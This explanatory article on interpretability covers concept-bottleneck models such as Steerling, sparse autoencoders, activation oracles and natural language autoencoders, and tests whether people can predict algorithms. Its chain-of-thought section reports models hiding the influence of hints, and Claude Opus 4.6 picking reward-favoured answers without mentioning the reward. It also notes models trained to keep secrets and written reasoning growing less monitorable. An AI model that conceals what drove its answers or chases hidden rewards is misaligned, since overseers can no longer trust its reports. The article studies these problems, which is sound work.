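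Unlike ordinary language models, Steerling was trained on text full of such gaps. An analyst could therefore hide "one missed payment" in an applicant's file and see how far the score for "refuse" falls. Guide Labs instead estimates this effect with a method called integrated gradients, which gradually changes the marker's numbers into the word's numbers and adds up the effects along the way. Steerling was trained on both the marker and the word but not on the blends between them, so hiding the word outright would be the safer test.

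### From documents to 33,732 labels

Guide Labs began with 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and computer code, and cut them into 44 million short chunks. An open language model from the company Mistral then described each chunk with 10 to 15 tags. For example, a passage about finding rare Pokémon got "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

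Software sorted these into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The Mistral model scored each cluster for coherence, and Guide Labs threw out about 17,000 of them. For each of the rest, the Mistral model wrote a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description. After merging near-duplicates, Guide Labs had a library of 33,732 concepts. About 38% belong to science, 15% to technology, 15% to social sciences and 8% to medicine. These shares reflect the training text, since nobody chose the concepts based on what patients or loan applicants need to know.

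A much smaller model was trained on 2.3 million of the labelled chunks and then labelled the entire training text, about 11 billion chunks. Its labels were somewhat worse than the original tags, averaging 2.94 rather than 3.62 on a scale where 2 means that a concept is weakly present and 3 that it is moderately present. The same Mistral model wrote the tags, named the clusters and gave these grades, which could have inflated them, but people who graded small samples gave grades about 0.4 points higher.

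Most of the labels apply to a whole chunk and not to particular words. If *k* is a concept's activation at each word, training looks at

chunk activation = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃) …

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three words, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training can increase this number by raising any of the three activations. Steerling's training data usually had no labels to confirm that a concept belonged to a particular word. The exception was about 400 million tokens with word-by-word labels, which Guide Labs used late in training.

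### How a word's score splits into concepts

Steerling's 32 ordinary layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers for each position in the text. In most language models, this list directly determines the score of every possible token. Steerling's concept module first splits the list into parts. For a token *y*,

score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W) + ε · W

Here kᵢ is the activation of named concept *i*, from 0 to 1, Kᵢ is that concept's list of numbers, and W is the token's list. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the results. The second sum covers 101,196 further concepts that the model learns during training without labels. The residual, ε, is whatever the concepts don't account for. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts count towards any one token.

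Suppose a lender uses Steerling to write to an applicant, and the letter so far reads "We refused your application because of a missed". The numbers in this table are invented:

| Part of the score | "payment" | "deadline" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept: consumer credit | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Named concept: scheduling | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Residual | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.0 |

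The 2.7 is an activation of 0.9 multiplied by a match of 3.0 between "consumer credit" and "payment". If an analyst removes "consumer credit", "payment" drops to 2.3 and "deadline" to 2.8, so the reason given in the letter would probably become a missed deadline. Anyone with the table can work this out without running the model, as the agreement condition requires.

The prediction is exact only if the analyst leaves the residual unchanged. The module calculates the residual by subtracting the concepts from the original list, so recalculating it after the edit would restore the 2.7. Because of this subtraction, the concepts and the residual always add up to the original list, so the module filters nothing out and isn't a bottleneck in the strict sense. Gao and colleagues describe designs with such a side channel as giving up some fidelity for better performance.

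Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the score the concepts supply. In the invented example it is (3.3 + 1.1) / 5.0 = 88%, which leaves 12% in the residual. The real residual was similar on average, at about 15% after the main training run, 12% after a second run and 11% after Guide Labs had trained the model to follow instructions. But the measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, and an unnamed concept is no more useful to an applicant than "unit 412". In the example, the named concepts supply only 66% of the score, and the real figure for named concepts could also be well below 89%.

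Training also pushes the unnamed concepts not to duplicate the named ones. This worked less well after instruction training, when the measure of overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86. Madsen and colleagues suspect that concepts behave differently in conversations than in ordinary documents.

As with the concept bottlenecks for images, people can read only the step from concepts to output. The concept module holds about 4% of the model's weights, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the rest.

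Most of the concepts are topics, which is a bigger problem for the applicant. If Steerling made the loan decision, she might learn that "consumer credit" and "employment history" had raised the score for "refused". But she already knew that her application was about credit and employment, and she couldn't tell from the list whether the lender would have approved her with a full year in the job.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

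A language model can give a fluent name to a cluster that means nothing to anyone, so Guide Labs tested the names on people. It picked 100 concepts from across the library and listed the words that are unusually common in text with each label. The measure is called lift:

lift = how often the word occurs in text with the label / how often it occurs in all text

If "mortgage" were one word in 200 under some label and one in 10,000 overall, its lift would be 50.

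Nine annotators, who saw only these word lists, named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. The 303 responses averaged 3.52. Annotators judged the list a recognisable concept (4 or 5) in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent in 17%. Agreement was moderate, with everyone giving the same verdict on whether the list was coherent for only 53% of the concepts.

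Eight annotators then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where any name came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The library's machine-written label | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the same subject | 2.08 |
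| A deliberately generic label | 1.62 |

Raters gave the machine-written labels a 4 or 5 in 79% of ratings, and the human-written ones in 63%. This is a good result for the library, especially since the annotators wrote their labels from the same lists that the raters used, while the Mistral model worked from tags. The machine-written labels had a smaller lead on lists that people had found incoherent, which suggests that the model was not just better at sounding plausible.

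The annotators only judged names for lists of words. They never saw Steerling's outputs, and nobody asked them to predict, check or challenge one. The study is therefore evidence that people can recognise many of the concepts, but it did not test whether the concepts help anyone understand what the model does.

It also doesn't show whether the variables inside the trained model match their names. To check this, Guide Labs had the Mistral model grade how well the tokens each concept promotes most fit its label. The average was 3.81 out of 5, where 3 means that many of the tokens are off topic and 4 means that most of them fit. The grader is given only the top tokens, so a concept could get a 5 and still carry other information.

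### Similar training text

Steerling can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble something it has written. This search measures only similarity. If a doctor asks about a drug dose and gets an answer together with a paragraph from a medical journal, the model might have given the same answer even if it had never seen that paragraph, though she would naturally assume that the answer came from the journal.

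To show that the paragraph influenced the output, Guide Labs would have to retrain the model without it or estimate the effect of doing so. Madsen and colleagues consider the standard way of estimating this unworkable at their scale, and they don't claim that the passages influenced the output. Even the similarity depends partly on a different model, which produced the numbers in the search index. A small network converts Steerling's numbers to match them. The doctor can still use the paragraph to check the dose, as she could with any search engine.

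### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues argue that readable concepts lower a language model's performance by a small amount that stays fixed as the model grows. They trained small models with and without the concept module and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The comparison covered both standard left-to-right models and diffusion models.

| Type of model | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute, without concepts | With concepts |
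|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 13% | 15% |
| Diffusion | 11% | 15% |

Madsen and colleagues warn against taking these results at face value as evidence that the models with concepts were catching up. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it made up 89% of the smallest one and held it back. The larger models had an advantage partly because the library made up a smaller share of them.

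The paper describes its experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude of compute, but the small models with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of only 31. Steerling took about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these. Extrapolating from the small models predicted its loss fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72), so performance with concepts seems to improve steadily with compute. But measuring how much the concepts hurt performance requires comparing Steerling with an equally large model without them, and the paper reports no such model.

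All four of the paper's interpretability measures also improved with compute. Larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and routed more of each score through the concept module. These measures cover how well the mechanism works and don't involve a reader.

The other evidence on cost comes from benchmarks. These are average scores, in per cent, for Steerling and other open models of similar size:

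| Model | Before instruction training (seven tests) | After instruction training (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not tested |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues stress that Steerling scores within about 10% of its peers, although they took 2 to 16 times as much compute to train. This is true in the first column, where the other models average 57.8. In the second column they average 45.4, and Steerling is 26% behind. The second column matters more to most people because they use models that follow instructions.

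It is hard to say how much of either gap is due to the concepts, because the other models had more compute and different training data. Guide Labs also made mistakes unrelated to the concepts. It hid too many words late in the main training run, which lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter from its best, and it included too little mathematics and code. The second run repaired much of this damage.

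In a small experiment, Guide Labs trained two models with 1.5 billion weights, one of which had no residual, so that everything had to pass through named or unnamed concepts. On a test of picking the right ending for a passage from four options, the model with the residual got about 36% right and the one without got 31%. Guessing would get 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing on this test, and Guide Labs kept the residual.

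### Whether editing a concept fixes the output

If the concepts drive the output, people should be able to correct the model by changing them. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes tracing harmful outputs, such as instructions for explosives, to the concepts behind them and then suppressing those concepts.

Guide Labs' own measurements are more mixed. The Mistral model graded texts for 72 random concepts, scoring from 0 to 2 how strongly each text expressed its concept and how well it read. After the main training run, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.91 for expression and 1.59 for quality. Boosting the concept inside Guide Labs' model scored 1.07 and 0.97, and had no effect for about a third of the concepts. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to boosting, which raised the scores to 1.25 and 1.06. Boosting therefore produces text that expresses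 the concept more strongly than prompting does, but reads noticeably worse.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested the version available in March 2026 on a problem where mistakes matter. They gave it 400 short patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or an emergency. Steerling flagged 51 of the 144. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between flagged and missed hazards of that kind, and changed them to see whether the model would do better. They also tried it with random concepts. These are the results for the 132 hazards in cases that a doctor had written for the study:

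| Change | Missed hazards it now flagged | Flagged hazards it now missed |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Relevant concepts set high, but within their normal range | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Every one of these changes did more harm than good, and the relevant concepts worked no better than random ones. A different technique did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. It corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong.

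The test has weaknesses. Before the edits, Steerling also flagged about 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell hazards from non-hazards, and there may have been little knowledge for the edits to bring out. Basu and colleagues chose the concepts by their activations, not their names, so they didn't test what a doctor would do with a readable list. They also describe the library as medical, but only about 8% of it is. They mention using repeatable text generation for two of the techniques they tried on Qwen but don't mention it for Steerling, so some of the changes in Steerling's answers may be due to chance.

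Still, the result can be reconciled with the explosives example. Suppressing a topic such as explosives can keep a model from writing about it, but deciding whether chest pain needs an ambulance is a judgement within a topic. The model may activate much the same medical concepts whether it catches the emergency or misses it.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to the design itself, arguing that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the final score, because they are part of the sum. But the objection is fair for the layers before the module, which may compute an answer in some other way and then activate concepts that fit it.

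Another objection concerns the assumption that a concept is a direction, meaning a fixed list of numbers that a model can add in larger or smaller amounts. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that made ordinary language models do four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He also found pairs of directions that each produced one task but together produced an unrelated one. Hewitt didn't test Steerling, whose concept module rules this out for the final score because the contributions to that score add up. But Guide Labs boosts concepts by adding their directions in earlier layers, where doubling the amount isn't guaranteed to double the effect.

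### Other readable designs

Steerling's concepts are named before training. Other designs make part of a language model easier to read, but people have to name the concepts afterward.

Backpack language models, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2023, give each word in the vocabulary several lists of numbers, called sense vectors. "Bank" might have one for money and one for rivers. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far, with no negative weights. A sense vector is the same in every sentence, so a researcher only has to study once which words it promotes. But the weights change with the context, and the model computes them with ordinary layers that people can't read. A linguist could learn a lot from such a model about how it treats a word, but an applicant it refused would learn little about why.

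Codebook features, a method from 2024, force a model's intermediate numbers into combinations of codes from a limited set. Learning the codes requires no labelled data. Many are understandable, but someone has to inspect each one to find out. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have reported results only for fairly small language models and a limited set of tasks.

In OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from November 2025, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. An engineer can then hope to follow a computation from start to finish, including the steps before the output, which Steerling leaves opaque. But somebody would have to translate the resulting wiring diagram before a judge or a patient could use it. Gao and colleagues warn that such strong sparsity can make training harder and the model less capable.

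PRISM, from 2026, explains its outputs with examples. Madsen and colleagues describe a model that forms each prediction from a small number of learned prototypes, each of which stands for a group of similar training passages. The passages have a different role in the explanation than they do in Steerling, because PRISM computes with the prototypes they belong to. Looking them up is about 500 times faster than estimating the influence of training data afterwards. A doctor or a lawyer could read the passages without learning new vocabulary, but would have to work out what they have in common, and two readers might reach different conclusions. Like the Backpack models, PRISM is much smaller than Steerling.

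## Describing the internals of ordinary language models in words

The language models that most people use have no layer of named concepts, so people have to work out after training what such a model computed. Researchers increasingly use other language models to describe the computation in words, and score each description by how well it predicts the first model's activations or behaviour. These scores don't measure whether a patient or a judge could use the description.

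### Naming a neuron from the texts that activate it

The usual procedure resembles what the lender's analyst did with unit 412, except that a second model reads the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and describes what they have in common. To score the description, researchers have a judge model use it to predict how the neuron will respond to new text.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, scored descriptions of neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in three ways. Given only a description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would activate on a passage with 95% accuracy when the comparison text was random. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activations guessed from the descriptions. Where a neuron was strongly active, the substitutes undid 73%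 of the damage that could be undone. Finally, a model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of other text.

Using random text makes the first test easy to pass. Suppose a neuron activates only on letters refusing a loan, and its description is "banking". The description would score close to 100% because refusal letters are all about banking and random passages rarely are, even though the neuron activates on almost no other text about banks. A description can also name something that accompanies the real trigger. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a label may score well and then fail when the data change.

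All three tests cover only when a neuron activates, not what it does to the output. This is why the automated description of the "John" neuron could leave out John.

### How sparse autoencoders find features

Many researchers stopped trying to interpret single neurons because each neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each one.

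Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three facts about applicants: a missed payment as (1, 0), a change of job as (0, 1) and a change of bank as (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (1.2, 1.6) could represent a change of bank, since they are exactly twice (0.6, 0.8). But someone reading each neuron separately might take them for a missed payment and a change of job.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of such combinations, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. In its simplest form, training minimises

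loss = (distance between the activation and its reconstruction)² + α × (sum of the feature strengths)

where α sets how heavily training penalises using many features. In the example, one feature with strength 2 reconstructs the activations perfectly, and so do two features with strengths 1.2 and 1.6. The penalty is 2α for the first and 2.8α for the second, so the autoencoder reports a change of bank. That would be wrong for an applicant who had missed a payment and changed jobs in just those proportions, but the reconstruction would still be perfect.

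This training does not reward readable features. Researchers name the features afterwards from the texts that activate them, so the names have the same weaknesses as neuron names.

### Different random seeds, different features

If an autoencoder finds the concepts a model uses, training it again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not a list of what the model "truly used".

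Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the older model GPT-2, again changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one pointing in nearly the same direction. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 30%, but the model was different and the dictionary was an eighth of the size.

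The average also obscures a split between many features that reappeared almost every time and a smaller group that almost never did. Removing unstable features did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features' descriptions were also more often about spelling, with 38.9% mentioning a substring, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

Unstable features are not just noise, because as a group they cover much the same part of the activation space in every run. Each autoencoder divides that part up differently, as two surveyors might map the same field with grids at different angles. Gerasimov and colleagues got more stable dictionaries by pooling features from many runs and keeping the ones that recurred.

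The reasons for refusing a loan can differ between equally accurate models. Seed dependence means they can also differ for a single model, because two analysts who train their own autoencoders on it could give the same applicant different reasons without either making a mistake.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Some researchers have therefore returned to neurons, which are part of the model and don't depend on a second network. Arora and colleagues found in January 2026 that a description using neurons can be as sparse as one using autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known confusing neurons.

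Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job comes from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a very small model on a scale up to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the change. He also thinks many seemingly unrelated jobs grew out of one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

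Cammarata says the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Unit 412 responds to missed payments and to changes of bank, which a researcher could reasonably call one job, detecting disruption in someone's payments. The unit would then count towards the 90%, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether the missed payment or the change of bank had counted against her.

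Anthropic's November study, by Shone and Dunlap, instead measured what neurons add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons could still serve different purposes at different times. The "John" neuron, for example, is used for two unrelated facts but contributes only the concept "John" each time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts.

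The number of neurons is a problem even if every one of them is well named. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the network they tested, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured other models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose twentyfold to about 286,000. Someone would have to choose which of these neurons to mention in a refusal letter. inneratom-ai has not yet published its planned test of the 90% claim itself.

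### Models that answer questions about activations

Another approach uses an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language, without needing a list of units. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) run the model under study on some text and copy its activations from one layer. They give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they scale the copied activations to match the size of the numbers at the placeholders and add them there. The oracle then answers as it would any other prompt.

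Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about the instructions a model had been given, yes/no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model.

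An oracle can score well without learning anything about how the model works, because it may reconstruct the text the model read and answer from that. Suppose an oracle correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a loan applicant has missed a payment. It may have only recovered that line of her file, which the lender could have read for itself. The answer doesn't show that the missed payment affected the decision.

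To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people and then showed them only a name. The oracles had to find facts that weren't in the text, such as the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. This is evidence that oracles can read more than the text, but an applicant couldn't rely on answers that are usually wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

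Users also cannot easily tell which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues admit that their oracle often gives an answer even when its confidence is low. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), earlier studies found that a language model's activations can show whether its answer is correct, but its stated confidence is almost no guide. The paper found the same problem in oracles.

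A predictive concept decoder reduces the activations to a short list of learned concepts that people can inspect, and a second model has to answer from that list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) say in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this forces the answers to be grounded in the mechanism. But training scores the answers and not the names of the concepts, so concept leakage is possible here too.

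### Turning activations into text and back

Oracles can train only on questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, avoided this limit with natural language autoencoders. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor gets close. The score is

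1 − (squared error of the reconstruction / squared error of always guessing the average activation)

so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before any obvious cue in the question. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not.

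They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The new line then ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. So at least some of the descriptions' content is connected to what the model does next.

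Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. If a verbaliser described every missed payment as a ship arriving late, for instance, the reconstructor could learn the code and score perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which lowered the score only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But the French translation would still describe a late ship, so the test doesn't rule out a consistent mistake about the meaning.

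In practice, the descriptions contain many false details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model used each description to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options. Another judge compared every claim in the description with the text the model had read:

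| Model described | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be both useful and false. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was revealing someone's real name, but the names it gave were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The last two surnames look a little like Grizzell, which may be why they helped the reconstructor.

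The percentages in the last column probably overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", a description that mentions rabbits may be right about the activation even though nothing in the text so far supports it. But an invented surname is hard to justify this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims, though claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones.

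Better training scores have not reduced false or unsupported claims. When Lek and colleagues trained their own versions for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude.

Several papers from 2026 try to fix this. Lek and colleagues reward the verbaliser for narrowing down the range of possible activations rather than for a single best guess, which kept most of the useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reconstruct the source text from the activation and then have a separate model answer questions about it, which recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method. Readers can inspect the reconstructed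 text, but even a perfect copy of a loan file wouldn't show what the model did with it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation. It explicitly does not assess whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute, which is what matters most to a refused applicant.

### The model's own written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought looks like a ready-made description of how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the chain of thought mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers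 checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the models mention hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

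In the study, a hint gave the model the answer, so it didn't need intermediate steps. On a long calculation, a model may have to write the steps down and use them, so the text is more likely to reflect how it reached the answer. The study therefore doesn't show that three quarters of written reasoning is false.

Newer models can also fail to mention what influenced their answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one, unless its instructions contained a line of code showing that even numbers would be rewarded. With that line, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The result comes from a single artificial prompt, and the behaviour was sensitive to changes in it.

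Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These reports don't measure how often a model mentions a hint, so they can't be compared directly with the 25%.

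Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. If a model writes that an applicant missed two payments but her file shows one, a clerk can find and correct the error. But when the reasoning leaves out a factor, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an applicant's postcode counted against her. Suppose also that the model mentions postcodes in a quarter of the cases where it uses them, and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention her postcode, the chance falls only to 43% (0.375 / 0.875).

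### Who can use these descriptions

Researchers write these descriptions for other researchers. One description of a Claude activation included the phrase "Artifact/function syntax context from 2025 Claude tooling", which is in ordinary English but would mean nothing to most people. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that asking an oracle questions could suit practitioners with little interpretability expertise, but they tested whether oracles could find hidden behaviour in models, not whether these practitioners could use the answers.

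None of the experiments above tested whether a doctor, judge or loan applicant could use a description. Most of the readers were language models. Two Anthropic researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, but only to check an automated grader. Guide Labs' study with annotators came closest, but it tested only the names of concepts.

The descriptions are already reaching the public. Šekrst and Geld note that Anthropic's announcement presented the autoencoders as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and that news reports repeated this without the technical paper's cautions. They worry that a regulator will treat a description as testimony, or the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence.

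Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have rules for avoiding such mistakes. They look for themes rather than details, give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions at neighbouring words, compare the description with the original text, and confirm important findings with another method. Applying these rules requires many descriptions and access to the model, but a refused applicant would probably get only one paragraph in a letter.

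## Experiments on whether people can predict a model or learn from it

Researchers can measure understanding by what people can do after studying a model. They ask participants to predict what the model will do with a new case, or check whether participants have become better at the model's task. These experiments don't necessarily show that people know why the model behaves as it does, because people can predict it well for the wrong reasons.

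### Predicting how an algorithm ranks posts

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people in the United States on 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each person got one algorithm and no description of it. They saw a feed of 12 political posts from Twitter/X, six that the algorithm had ranked near the top and six near the bottom, and could ask for more. They then practised on ten pairs of posts, guessing which one the algorithm ranked higher and finding out whether they were right. The test was 30 more pairs without feedback. Random guessing would get 50% right.

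The experiment tested a theory that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three criteria:

- **Available:** the concept behind the ranking comes readily to mind. One algorithm failed this because it ranked posts by commas as a share of all punctuation, which hardly anyone would think to check.
- **Compact:** the algorithm's behaviour forms a single idea. One that failed favoured either good or bad writing, depending on whether the post had more than the median number of likes.
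- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the concept as people would. One that failed was supposed to rank posts by how caring they were, but the small language model behind it made too many mistakes on political posts.

Participants were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% of the time for the other twenty. Their accuracy was 79.6% for the least predictable of the five and 61.6% for the most predictable of the twenty. Algorithms that met one or two criteria were not measurably easier to predict than those that met none.

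Two of the five predictable algorithms used the large language model GPT-4o, one to rate how well written a post was and the other to rate how factual it sounded. Nobody could follow GPT-4o's arithmetic by hand, but people know what good writing looks like. The comma algorithm only counts and divides, yet participants did little better than chance on it. Computational simplicity (how little calculation an algorithm needs) is therefore different from cognitive simplicity (how easily a person can grasp and apply the idea behind it). But participants scored just over 60% when GPT-4o rated posts by how much they concerned time, probably because few thought of time as a possible topic.

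This complicates the case for short, readable models. A language model that ranked loan applications by a familiar concept could be easier to predict than a two-line formula. But it would be hard to align the model with people on a concept like affordability, which even loan officers may apply differently.

The comma algorithm was also hard to predict partly because nobody told participants what it did. Participants who described their algorithm completely correctly got 97.5% of the pairs right, so most could probably have predicted the comma ranking after reading one sentence about it. A lender that posts its points table discloses its concepts in the same way. Telling people the rule would probably help less when the rule isn't compact, because they would still have to combine its parts for every case.

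### Right predictions from wrong theories

Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm correctly or nearly so, but some of the others still predicted it well. Ranking the test pairs by replies, retweets or views gave the same results as ranking them by likes, so someone who wrongly believed that retweets mattered could get a perfect score. One participant was right 87% of the time by putting the post with fewer words on top, although her algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views.

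A wrong theory like this fails when someone acts on it. If an algorithm counts only likes, a user who persuades friends to retweet a post won't move it up the feed. A loan applicant might notice that a lender refuses nearly everyone on her street and predict its decisions well from people's addresses. But if the lender bases its decisions on missed payments, which are common there, moving house won't get her the loan.

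Popowski and colleagues say that their study covers only what an algorithm does, not how it works inside or when it makes errors. They didn't test whether people could change a post to get it ranked higher, though they suggest this for later work. A refused applicant needs this kind of knowledge about what would change the result.

The test was also easier than many real predictions, because every pair combined a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. In lending, for example, applicants close to the cutoff are more likely to dispute a decision, and people who can tell obvious approvals from obvious refusals may do much worse on these close cases. The feeds contained only political posts, and the algorithms did not change over time or adapt to the user.

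The theory is less surprising than the scores make it seem, because people who know the concept and apply it as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm correctly almost by definition. The researchers also decided which algorithms met which criteria, and they admit there is no clear line between compact and not compact. The more informative result is that people did badly when a single criterion failed, and tended to fall back on what they already believed about social media. Among participants whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar counts, 44% thought it used them. Similarly, an applicant who is refused without being given reasons may assume that her income was too low.

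### Seeing the weights and missing the mistake

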